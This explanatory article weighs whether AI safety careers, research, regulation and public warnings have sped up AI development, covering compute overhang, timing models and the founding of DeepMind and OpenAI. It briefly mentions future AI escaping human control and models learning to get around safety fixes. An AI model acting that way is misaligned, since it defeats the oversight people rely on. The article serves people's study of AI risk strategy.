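# Can trying to reduce AI risk speed up AI? How people weigh the possible harm of their careers, policies and public warnings

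## What is the worry, and who has it?

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from doing serious harm. Many people who work on it fear most that a future system more capable than any human will escape human control or help someone carry out an attack that kills enormous numbers of people. Some founders of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general AI models (the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), started out with the same fear. Over the past decade or so, people with this fear have published warnings, done research, pressed governments for rules and taken jobs inside the companies. Some of them have come to suspect that these efforts also speed up AI development, which would leave less time to prepare for powerful systems when they had wanted more.

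Someone thinking of going into safety research worried on an internet forum that "working on AI safety" might just mean "working on AI". Attempts to build a safe system could advance the field until somebody was able to build a dangerous one, or careless people could get hold of a discovery made for the sake of safety. The same person suggested a possible reply, that refusing safety work for this reason is a bit like refusing to go to the hospital because the car might crash on the way. Whether that comparison holds depends on the odds. A drive to the hospital is much less dangerous than most of the illnesses that call for one, but nobody has comparable figures for safety research.

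### The argument, step by step

Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. An act adds something to AI development: money, talent, ideas, or a sense of urgency.
2. The addition brings powerful AI sooner than it would otherwise have come.
3. If powerful AI comes sooner, people have less time to make it safe.
4. With less time, a catastrophe is more likely. So the act has raised the chance of catastrophe, whatever the person who did it intended.

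80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people who want to do good with their careers, applies this reasoning to jobs. According to its article *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, heavily revised in 2024), the overwhelming majority of roles at frontier AI companies probably speed up progress. Researchers and engineers do so directly, while people who promote products or seek investment do so indirectly, by making the company more successful. 80,000 Hours calls this simple argument "very powerful" but adds many caveats.

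The caveats are necessary because each step can fail by itself. A company may already have more talent than it can use. Rivals may have been about to find the same idea. Or the extra months may pass without anyone learning much that makes AI safer. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks this would have happened under early proposals for a pause. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers about the dangers of strong AI, and compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026, Amodei had come to believe that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

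In this debate, "capabilities" means what an AI system can do, regardless of whether it does what people want safely. Safety research aims to make AI systems controllable, understandable or less likely to cause catastrophe. Acceleration is any effect that makes powerful AI arrive earlier than it otherwise would.

The word "otherwise" in that last definition refers to the counterfactual effect of an act, which is the difference between what happens if someone acts and what would have happened if they had not. Suppose a team publishes a new training method in March that a rival would have published in September. The team's counterfactual effect is to make the method available six months earlier. The arrival date of powerful AI may move by less than that, or not at all if a shortage of chips was holding the field back all along. It could also move by more than six months if the March paper attracts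 investors who pay for research that nobody would have funded in September. People who feel guilty about contributing to AI, and people who tell them not to, both tend to skip this comparison and look only at the contribution.

### Four routes from good intentions to faster AI

Well-meaning people might speed AI up in at least four ways.

- **Public warnings.** Alarm about AI can inspire people to build it themselves: the press introduced OpenAI as a company that would keep AI from destroying the world, as *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* recalls, and OpenAI went on to create the text generator GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E. Harm that comes from drawing notice to a technology, even when every fact about it was already public, goes by the name of attention hazard.
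- **Safety research.** Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, made models easier to control and, as 80,000 Hours notes, arguably sped up the whole field as well. A gain of this kind is a capabilities externality, meaning a gain in general capabilities that comes as a side effect of safety research.
- **Public policy.** A law might hold AI back for some years while chip factories keep running, so that developers leap ahead once it lapses. The stock of unused computing power that makes such a leap possible is a compute overhang.
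- **A job at an AI company.** An engineer may join in the hope of making the company more careful, and then spend most working days making its next model stronger.

The policy example fits the four steps less neatly than the others. The law might still delay powerful AI. But the last stretch of development would go by faster, so researchers would have less time to study models very similar to the dangerous ones.

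The effects of any of these acts can spread through race dynamics, in which each developer hurries or cuts safety because it fears falling behind. A stronger model at one company may push the others to move faster, and the company's methods may leak. But 80,000 Hours mentions in a footnote that companies also compete for the same chips, staff and investment, so one company's gain can be another's loss. Speeding up one company therefore doesn't necessarily speed up the field by the same amount.

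### Three questions that people run together

Many disputes about acceleration make no progress because the two sides are answering different questions: whether an action speeds up AI at all, by how much, and whether the speedup is bad on balance.

Whether an act speeds up AI, by how much, and whether it makes catastrophe more likely overall are separate questions. Suppose an act brings powerful AI forward by *d* days, and each lost day adds *r* to the probability of catastrophe. Suppose it also lowers that probability by *b* in some other way, for instance by improving a company's safeguards. The first two answers depend only on *d*, but the act makes catastrophe more likely overall only if *d* × *r* is greater than *b*. As an invented example, if the act brings AI forward by two days, each lost day adds one in a million to the probability of catastrophe, and better safeguards subtract three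 in a million, the act lowers the probability by one in a million.

Nobody has measured *r*, and it is unlikely to be constant, since losing a day years before the critical moment may do less harm than losing one just before it. People who think faster development does not add to the danger put *r* at zero or below, so no value of *d* would worry them. The calculation also leaves out the good that earlier AI might do. Amodei writes of a father who died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later, and anyone who expects AI to bring such cures has to count delay as a harm.

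Separating these questions shows that some views that seem opposed are compatible. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* takes one of the strictest positions in the literature. It argues that for anyone who sees more than a 10% chance that unaligned AGI (artificial general intelligence that does not share human aims) leads to catastrophe, speeding up public progress is "obviously bad", and that exceptions need far better evidence than people usually ask for. Yair Halberstadt, a software engineer, argues in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (2026) that people who turn down safety jobs at the big companies will not slow OpenAI "one jot", because someone equally good will take the post. The first claim is about whether acceleration is bad and the second is about how much of it one refusal prevents, so they could both be true. If they are, someone who refuses such a job is right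 that acceleration is harmful but does not reduce that harm by refusing.

The sorting does not settle other disagreements, but it does show where they lie. Amodei's strategy for Anthropic is a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company adopts responsible practices and its rivals copy them to avoid losing staff and customers. The strategy works best when the company is ahead, and Amodei (2026) concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees that Anthropic's racing leads others to race. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the practices rivals would copy are still "woefully inadequate", so the gain in safety is too small to justify the acceleration. Both accept that Anthropic speeds AI up but disagree about how much safety its strategy produces,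 the *b* in the sum, and neither has a way to measure it.

Many people cannot tell whether their own efforts to reduce AI risk do more good than harm overall. This is called sign uncertainty.

### Who asks

Students and people changing careers ask about this most openly, since they have not yet committed themselves. 80,000 Hours answers that "it's complicated", based on three surveys of people it regards as experts. As a rule of thumb, it suggests avoiding work that mainly speeds up progress towards AI that would transform society, though it says the rule does not always settle the matter. It also lists stress among the drawbacks of a job at a frontier AI company, because a conscientious employee has to keep checking whether the role does harm.

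Researchers face the question whenever they choose a topic or decide how widely to share a result. In November 2026 they were arguing about "prosaic" alignment, which tries to make today's kinds of AI systems do what people want. As Halberstadt summarizes the dispute, critics say that a company has to align a model before deploying it, so this research speeds up product releases, and that it may never work on far more capable systems. They add that it may prevent smaller accidents that would frighten humanity into stopping AI development. Defenders reply that the lessons may carry over to those systems, and that even a limited method would let people safely use a somewhat stronger AI to help with the harder research.

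The question is more painful for staff already inside the companies, because an honest answer could mean losing their work. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, never had to leave a frontier AI company. But in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) describes years of "motivated reasoning" when he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm. Some employees left in 2026, including Benton (2026), who wrote *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, and Jacob Coxon, whose departure features in PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Company heads face the question too. Amodei recalls "the basic, haunting question of whether to work in the field at all", which became more urgent around 2016 when no easy answers appeared.

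Funders and campaigners make decisions that affect more than their own work. One adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours thought that a single extra researcher among thousands would hardly advance capabilities, but added that this reasoning does not apply to large companies or funders. Donors must often choose between funding alignment research and funding efforts to slow AI down. Herd and cousin_it (2026) debated this choice in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* They exchanged and revised statements in private until both were content to publish, and their views ended up much closer than they began.

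Campaigners also have to worry that success may produce the opposite of what they want. *PauseAI and E/Acc Should Switch Sides* applies this worry to both the activists who want a halt and the "effective accelerationists" who want more speed. It argues that accelerationists should accept some caution now because a disaster could turn the public against AI for decades, as Chernobyl turned people against nuclear power. Its title suggests that activists should, by the same reasoning, want less caution now, but few of them would be comfortable with that because it would mean welcoming the conditions for a disaster.

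Officials face the same problem, but they also have a foreign rival to consider. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that in September 2026 American legislators were begging the Speaker of the House to keep Congress in session and act on AI. David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, objected that a slowdown would let less scrupulous adversaries catch up. Amodei partly agrees, saying that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows.

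### The setting in late 2026

StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. AI now does much of the work of building AI. As of May, Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. At OpenAI, agents finished an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On 12 September, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI all endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour span, by Berkowitz's count. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, found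 that other technology leaders resented the idea that their companies could not keep AI safe on their own.

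## Would faster development make a catastrophe more likely?

The case against acceleration assumes that having more time makes people safer. If researchers would learn nothing useful in an extra year, losing that year to faster development does no harm. If waiting is itself dangerous, faster development may do some good.

### What people could do with more time

Some safety work has to happen in sequence. Researchers must find a fault before they can design a fix, and they need the fix before they can test whether a model has learned to get around it, so ten times as many researchers would not finish ten times sooner. Governments also have to work in steps. A parliament has to pass a law before an agency can hire inspectors, and new inspectors need practice. The public mostly learns about a technology by living with it for a while.

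In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, models how long safety research might take as AI advances from fully automating software engineering to outdoing top human experts at nearly everything. In Gan's scenario, this advance takes 18 months at full speed. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, and each equal addition halves the monthly risk of catastrophe from all later AI systems. The final system needs almost six halvings before its risk falls to about 5% a month. Raising safety research's share of a company's computing power from 5% to 100% makes learning less than three times as fast. Even at 100%, each halving takes 2.9 months, so reaching the 5% level takes at least 17 months.

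That limit is an assumption, and so are most of the other figures. The scenario's 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, while the median estimates in the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites are 5 to 10%. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

The model is more useful for showing when extra time helps. Slowing down spreads the same advances over more months, so people live alongside each dangerous AI model for longer. This is worthwhile only if they learn enough in the meantime. In Gan's model, if safety research achieves nothing, limiting capability research so that the 18 months become 30 raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

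*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets out a doubt about how much time institutions need. If superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) turns out to be aligned, people can ask it to solve their other problems, so perhaps only alignment needs work beforehand. That conclusion seems hasty, because governments have to settle who controls such a system, and under what rules, before anyone can safely rely on its advice.

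### The compute overhang

The best-known argument that delay can backfire is the compute overhang argument. It holds that unused chips pile up while training is limited, and that once the limit ends, capabilities rise quickly towards where they would have been without it.

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, refused to sign the March 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause, and later explained why to Sebastian Mallaby for the biography *The Infinity Machine*. Hassabis imagined a ten-year moratorium during which chips and data centers kept improving. By the end, a prodigy in their parents' garage would own "a home computer with the power of a data center". This scenario raises a concern about the number of developers as well as their speed. Today a few leading developers know each other and might cooperate, but after such a moratorium anybody might build a dangerous system.

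*AI pause will likely backfire* attributes almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment to sudden jumps in capability, because they leave less time to see what an AI is doing and correct it. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* replies that a jump after a pause makes the pause harmful only if two other things are both true. Most progress on alignment must come from studying models close to superhuman, and the rebound must be so fast that, by the time AI reaches any given level, researchers have learned less than they would have without the pause.

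As an invented example, suppose a dangerous model needs 64 times today's computing power, and the supply doubles every six months. Without a pause, the model arrives in three years, and researchers work with steadily stronger models for all 36 months. With a three-year pause, after which developers need one more year to catch up, researchers get 36 months with today's models and 12 with stronger ones. If researchers learn *k* times as much in a month with stronger models as in a month with today's, the pause leaves them better prepared when 36 + 12*k* is greater than 36*k*, or when *k* is below 1.5. If catching up takes two years, the pause leaves them better prepared when *k* is below 3.

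Much depends on the size of the jump. A commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* calculated that effective computing power could jump 32,000-fold after three years. One source of growth in that calculation doubles every year, which makes it eight times larger after three years, so the other sources must account for a factor of about 4,000. For comparison, a supply that doubles every six months grows 64-fold in three years.

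One answer in the same discussion is that chip makers would also slow down during a pause. AI chips ran short even without one, which suggests that manufacturers expand cautiously, and they would presumably be even more cautious if their largest customers stopped training bigger models. Defenders of the overhang argument respond that customers would keep buying chips to run existing models, which becomes more plausible as AI products earn more money.

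A pause can also cover chip production and research into better algorithms, so that no stock builds up. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that the stock matters only if developers can evade the limit or if the limit suddenly ends. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* finds none, but AI Impacts doubts that history offers a close parallel, so the lack of examples is weak evidence either way.

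Developers could also spend the extra computing power on safety. In Gan's scenario, computing power quadruples during a year's wait. A company could then follow its original development schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety research. This cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 2%, although customers get no service until the process ends. Gan also finds that an early year-long pause in which nobody learns anything lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points, because the company afterwards moves faster through the levels at which its models are most dangerous. That result assumes that a jump of a given size is equally dangerous however fast it happens, which people who worry about overhang deny.

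Growing computing power would also shorten the time a country needs to catch up by cheating during a pause. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a country six months behind a rival that has stopped would at first need 12 months to catch up. After two years of chip growth, it would need less than six months, leaving the rival less time to respond. In Gan's example, voluntary cooperation can last about 19 months, or about 25 if both countries carry out verified safety research.

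The overhang argument can also be used to support acceleration. If developers use new chips as soon as they arrive, no stock of unused chips builds up that could allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities later. But their success may also attract investment in more chip factories, which would add to the supply that acceleration was supposed to use up.

### Why the stage matters

Losing a month years before dangerous models exist probably matters less than losing a month when researchers can study those models and use AI to help. Amodei assumed the same thing when he complained that the models of 2023 were too weak to learn much from. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) includes this idea in a model with two phases, before and after AGI becomes available. In the second phase, researchers get a "safety windfall" because they can test the real system and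 use it for alignment research.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, safety work reduces the risk by 5% a year before AGI. After AGI arrives, the rate rises to 70% a year for about four months, then falls to 25% for a year and lower after that. A month of safety work just after AGI arrives therefore removes almost 10% of the remaining risk, compared with less than half a percent for a month beforehand. Bringing AGI forward by a month would lower the risk if developers then waited an extra month before deploying it. But no developer is far enough ahead to wait for long.

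Gan's model favors an early pause, but "early" there means soon after an AI can automate software engineering, a point today's developers have not reached. In the model, the first month of a pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by about three percentage points, and later months help less. A pause that begins after month 16 makes things worse, because by then the existing AI is dangerous even if nobody improves it, and little development remains that new knowledge could make safer.

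The remaining disagreement is about whether lessons from weaker models carry over to stronger ones. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the 18 months, and half of what researchers learn at the start stops being useful, Gan's best time to begin a year-long pause moves from the start of the period to month nine.

Three percentage points a month is about one in a thousand per day. That is one possible value for *r*, the probability of catastrophe that each lost day adds. It applies when the whole field loses a day at the most valuable moment in a scenario with a starting risk of 75%. If the starting risk is 5%, the same formula gives about 0.4 points a month.

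### Differential development

Differential development is the idea that the order in which technologies arrive matters more than how fast they arrive overall. For example, a vaccine does far more good before an outbreak than after it. For AI, this means sooner developing ways to test and control systems and, where possible, delaying work that makes them more powerful.

The best order in which to develop technologies is often hard to judge. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered whether to promote brain emulation, running a copy of a human brain on a computer. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 27*, this looks better to people who doubt that humans can solve the problem of controlling AI on their own, and worse to people who fear that the research would first produce a crude brain-inspired AI or that the world would have to survive two upheavals, first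 from emulations and then from AI. The notes also report Bostrom's view that faster computer hardware is probably not a good thing.

The advantage of changing the order is fairly clear in Gan's model. Suppose a company stops improving its models for a year. If it uses the freed computing power for safety research, it learns more than four times as fast as it would if it used all its computing power to serve customers. Either way, the delay is the same. A rule could also move computing power from customers to safety research and leave capability research alone. That would cause no delay, and in the model it cannot raise the risk even if the safety research proves worthless. The difficulty in practice is telling safety research from capability research.

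### What delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. If the patient waits, a better surgeon may become available, but the patient may die before then.

Bostrom's model counts only people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that after a successful launch of superintelligence, medicine would keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Their life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If an immediate launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it still raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so for any *x* below about 97%. If success adds only 20 years of life, the threshold drops to 33%.

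People can also wait for a safer launch. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before it (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after it (1/1,400), *p* the risk of launching today and *r*ₛ the continuous yearly rate at which safety work shrinks that risk. The wait that gives existing people the most expected years of life is

*t* = (1/*r*ₛ) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*ₛ) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists the results, including these:

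| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 95% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

The startling advice in the top row depends on how much people value future years. If they value each year 3% less than the one before it, the advice for a 50% risk and no safety progress changes from "launch now" to "never".

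Faster development makes a catastrophe more likely in Bostrom's two-phase model, described above, but he argues that people alive today can still be better off because fewer of them die before the benefits arrive. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth": reach AGI quickly, then pause briefly before full deployment. Suppose that AGI is five years away and would carry a 50% risk of catastrophe if launched today. In the model, the best choice for people alive today would be to skip the five years, if they could, and then wait 1.3 years before launch. At Bostrom's rates, the risk would then be about 26%. Taking the full five years and then waiting the same 1.3 years would lower it to about 20%.

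Most of the replies object to counting only people alive today. Two decades ago, according to *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Bostrom also counted future generations and concluded that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point could be worth a delay of over 10 million years. In the discussion of the new paper, one critic argued that its moral assumption determines its conclusion, and that governments do care about people not yet born, since they plan to contain nuclear waste for centuries. Bostrom answered that governments spend much more on their present citizens, and defended the life-years view as one "component in a more plausible complex view".

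Existing people also care about more than their own years of life. In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Haggstrom objects that most people would never accept a large risk of extinction in exchange for living to 1,000, and that developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before taking that risk. These objections are strong reasons not to read the model as policy advice, and Bostrom agrees that it does not support any particular policy. However, they do not change the arithmetic about deaths during a delay.

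People who count future generations can still have a reason to hurry, because advanced AI might protect humanity from engineered pandemics or war. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs those dangers against the danger from AI and finds that accepting an AI risk of a few percent could be rational. Roughly, waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety work removes more risk than another year of exposure to other dangers adds. If those dangers have a one in 1,000 chance of ending civilization each year, waiting must lower the risk from AI by more than about a tenth of a percentage point a year. Delay is much easier to justify here than in Bostrom's model, which also counts ordinary deaths against it.

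| Acceleration is | When |
|---|---|
| Harmful | Safety research is productive, and the lost months are ones in which researchers could have studied models close to the dangerous ones |
| Harmful | Chips and capabilities advance faster while safety knowledge does not |
| Roughly neutral | The lost months come so early that researchers would have learned little that still applies later |
| Helpful | Developers reach AGI sooner and use the time they gain for a longer pause before deployment |
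| Helpful | It uses up spare computing power and so makes the last stretch slower |
| Helpful | Safety research achieves little, and advanced AI would reduce other serious dangers |
| Helpful to people alive today, though catastrophe becomes more likely | AI would greatly lengthen their lives, and only their interests count |

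## Have warnings about AI sped up its development?

Anyone who warns that AI could end humanity is also claiming that AI will be very powerful, and listeners can act on that second claim alone. Investors may see a huge market. Founders may decide that more careful people should build the technology, and start a company to do it. Students may choose the field because it sounds important, and governments may conclude that they cannot let another country build it first. A warning can therefore bring money, talent or urgency to the work its author hoped to slow.

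### How a familiar fact can still do harm

Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) introduced terms for this sort of harm. An information hazard is a risk that arises when people spread, or might spread, true information that could cause harm or help somebody to cause it. The danger can lie in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or just in a general idea. For example, a capable team that hears of using nuclear fission in a bomb may be able to work out the details.

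Bostrom explains that drawing attention to an idea can create an attention hazard without revealing any new information, because a person who wants to do harm has countless options and must search through them. If defenders talk constantly about viral attacks, they show an attacker where to look.

People who build AI seldom intend harm, but they still have to decide what to work on. In 2010 an ambitious programmer or investor could choose among hundreds of promising fields, and most experts thought AGI was a fantasy. A persuasive argument that machine intelligence would decide humanity's future made it easier to choose AI. By 2026 people no longer need a warning to notice AI. An attention hazard should therefore be greatest when few people are paying attention, so the early warnings are the most likely to have sped up AI development.

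Bostrom did not recommend silence. Clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often draw attention to it, as when a government's ban turns a dull book into a bestseller. He conceded that studying existential risk might do more harm than good, and wrote that "one likes to believe" such studies reduce risk on balance, but he offered no evidence that they do. Three years later he published a book that became part of the best-known case of warnings that may have sped up AI development.

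### From Yudkowsky to DeepMind and OpenAI

The case begins with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. He at first wanted to build superintelligent AI as soon as possible. He then came to believe that it would kill everyone unless people learned to control it first, and spent the next two decades warning people. Critics argue that those warnings helped lead to two of today's frontier AI companies, though some parts of this account are much better documented than others.

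*The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, is a main source for the early history. It describes Yudkowsky's influence on Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders. It is hard to tell how much this influence mattered, because Legg had other sources for the same ideas. He has said that he came to expect AGI by the late 2020s after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a mostly cheerful book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

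There is better evidence that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, a billionaire investor who was already giving money to the Singularity Institute. Legg and Demis Hassabis met Thiel through the institute's annual conference in 2010, and he became DeepMind's first major backer. Hagey credits Yudkowsky with the introduction, while the journalist Sam Alton, in *The end is nigh*, says more cautiously that Yudkowsky "played a role" in it. Hassabis has said that he planned the approach in advance and opened with chess, which both men played. A founder that determined might well have reached Thiel, or someone equally rich, without Yudkowsky's help.

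Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014, and in August Elon Musk recommended it in a public post that called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The post leaves little doubt that the book impressed him, but it is weaker evidence that the book changed what he did, because he was already worried about AI before it came out. He had invested in DeepMind before Google bought the company in January 2014, and he told an interviewer that June that he had done so to keep an eye on AI, not to make a return.

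The founding of OpenAI is the best-documented part, because the founders wrote down their reasons at the time. On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, emailed Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that if so, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email later became public in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI launched in December 2015. Two months later Musk complained to his colleagues that DeepMind, by then part of Google, was causing him "extreme mental stress".

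These emails suggest that Altman and Musk acted on a combination of beliefs. Altman had read Bostrom too, and had written in a February 2015 blog post that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. That belief gave him a reason to care about AI, but on its own it could have led him to fund research or lobby for laws. He and Musk started a rival laboratory because they also believed that AI was inevitable and that the wrong company was winning.

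In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that pays for much of the work on AI risk, promised OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The foundation wrote on its public grant page that it expected the partnership to do more good than the money itself. In a 2024 account of its dispute with Musk, OpenAI wrote that its nonprofit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, so the foundation's share was perhaps a fifth. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, so any effect the grant had on OpenAI's speed came in the early years.

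In a post on 3 February 2023, reproduced by Smoking Robot (2023), Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when almost nobody took AGI seriously, and been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman is a good witness to that decision because he was present for it. But he is in no special position to rank everyone who has advanced AI, and he had a motive to needle Yudkowsky, who regarded OpenAI as a catastrophe. *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) suggests that Altman may have been trolling, since he added that Yudkowsky might someday deserve the Nobel Peace Prize.

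Yudkowsky has said that he cried alone at night after OpenAI was founded, and has written that its launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival". But Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute to reduce risks from AI, welcomed OpenAI in his 2017 book *Life 3.0* as a sign that things were going well. Since at least some prominent people in AI safety approved of what Musk had done, OpenAI's founding can't be blamed solely on him misreading a warning.

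### Would it have happened anyway?

None of this proves that the warnings made powerful AI come sooner, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them, though people have tried to imagine it.

In the most detailed attempt to imagine AI's history without these warnings, Yudkowsky never speaks to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman, and no respected scientist worries about AGI. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do not exist. Researchers still discover deep learning, and engineers at Google and Microsoft still build language models, but they sell them as dull office software. Nobody talks about general intelligence or making models larger, so investment grows slowly for years while chip factories multiply. When companies finally notice around 2027 that bigger models work much better, they can spend billions of dollars on far better hardware than the real companies had in 2024. Progress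 is then rapid, and it happens at companies where safety means little more than fixing bugs and keeping customers happy.

The author admits that a made-up story is not evidence. Still, it shows that the usual accusation rests on the assumption that, without the warnings, people would have had the same safety research and more time to do it. In the imagined history they have more calendar time but hardly use it, and the last stretch is shorter. This is the compute overhang argument applied to the past, and it has the same weakness, because it requires chips to keep improving even though their most eager buyers have disappeared. In the story, other uses, including cryptocurrency, sustain demand for a while, and regulators break up the monopoly on the machines that make advanced chips. Without those lucky events, the late rush would be slower.

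It also requires that nobody else raise the alarm in fifteen years, which seems unlikely. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design better machines, and remarked that it would have to be docile enough to stay under control. Someone looking at a language model in 2023 could have had the same thought without Yudkowsky's help.

In an online debate over whether AI safety advocates had, in effect, created OpenAI, one participant first rejected the claim, then accepted it because of Tegmark's welcome, but concluded that OpenAI had not needed the advocates' help. The participant argued that AI was always going to matter a great deal and that, in a market economy, several companies were always going to compete over it. The participant also thought the founders would have claimed noble reasons anyway, such as preventing a monopoly, because people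 like to think well of themselves, though billionaires might have needed a different pitch.

That is a persuasive argument that DeepMind would have had rivals anyway. But the participant allows that they might have appeared "on a different timeline", and the timeline is what matters to anyone worried about acceleration. In both the imagined history and the argument from competition, AI might have come later without the warnings, but the delay would not have helped.

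Several of the discoveries behind modern AI did not come from fear of it. A University of Toronto team built AlexNet, the image recognizer that started the deep learning boom, in 2012. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. OpenAI bet early and heavily on size, and its GPT-3, in 2020, was more than 100 times larger than GPT-2. It released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, while Google was keeping comparable systems mostly to itself. Google hurried after that. The warnings probably did not produce the key inventions, but through OpenAI they may have led companies to start competing to scale and sell them earlier. A year or two earlier is a reasonable guess, but only a guess.

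Those would have been early years, when lost time probably mattered less than it does now. One must also weigh the loss against what safety-minded founders did with their influence. One defender of the record argues that AGI would otherwise have come from finance or a purely commercial laboratory, and that companies whose leaders at least discuss the danger are a clear improvement. Yudkowsky takes the opposite view. The two sides disagree mainly about how much good those leaders' concern has done.

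### "Our rivals will get there first"

Companies and governments have used the argument in Altman's 2015 email ever since. Fortune (2026) describes the theory inside the frontier companies that they must reach powerful AI first because no rival will act as responsibly, which every company can believe about the others at the same time.

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of an AI race can be dangerous even if no race exists, because it discourages cooperation and makes caution look like surrender. It may also start a real race. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh questioned how much evidence there was that China was racing toward superintelligence. Both papers are based on history and policy, and neither measures by how many months the rhetoric has sped up or slowed AI development.

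*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the mechanism more exactly. Each team has some capability and chooses how careful to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus care finishes first. The probability that its AI is safe equals its level of care. Enmity between the teams, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team is just as happy for a rival to build safe AI as to build it itself, to 1, where it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a catastrophe.

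Suppose the teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader is too careful, the runner-up can win by being less careful. The most care the leader can take without giving the runner-up a reason to try this is Δ/*e*, where *e* is enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's care is 0.6 and the chance of catastrophe is 40%. If enmity rises to 1 and the teams' technology stays the same, the leader's care falls to 0.3 and the chance of catastrophe rises to 70%.

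Insisting that it would be a disaster for Google or China to win the race raises *e*, the model's term for enmity. OpenAI's leaders knew this. In a 2018 email to Musk that also came out in the lawsuit, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman argued for a "better red than dead" outlook, adding that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". In the model's terms, Brockman wanted OpenAI to keep its enmity low, but the company was founded to stop Google from winning the race, a purpose that encouraged enmity.

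The atomic bomb is the usual historical comparison, as a case where a warning about a rival can start a project that continues after the rival is no longer a threat. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The letter had little effect at first, and a British report in 1941 did more to get a full program going. But fear of a German bomb motivated many of the scientists, and when it became clear that Germany had no serious program, nearly all of them kept working. Joseph Rotblat was a rare exception who left.

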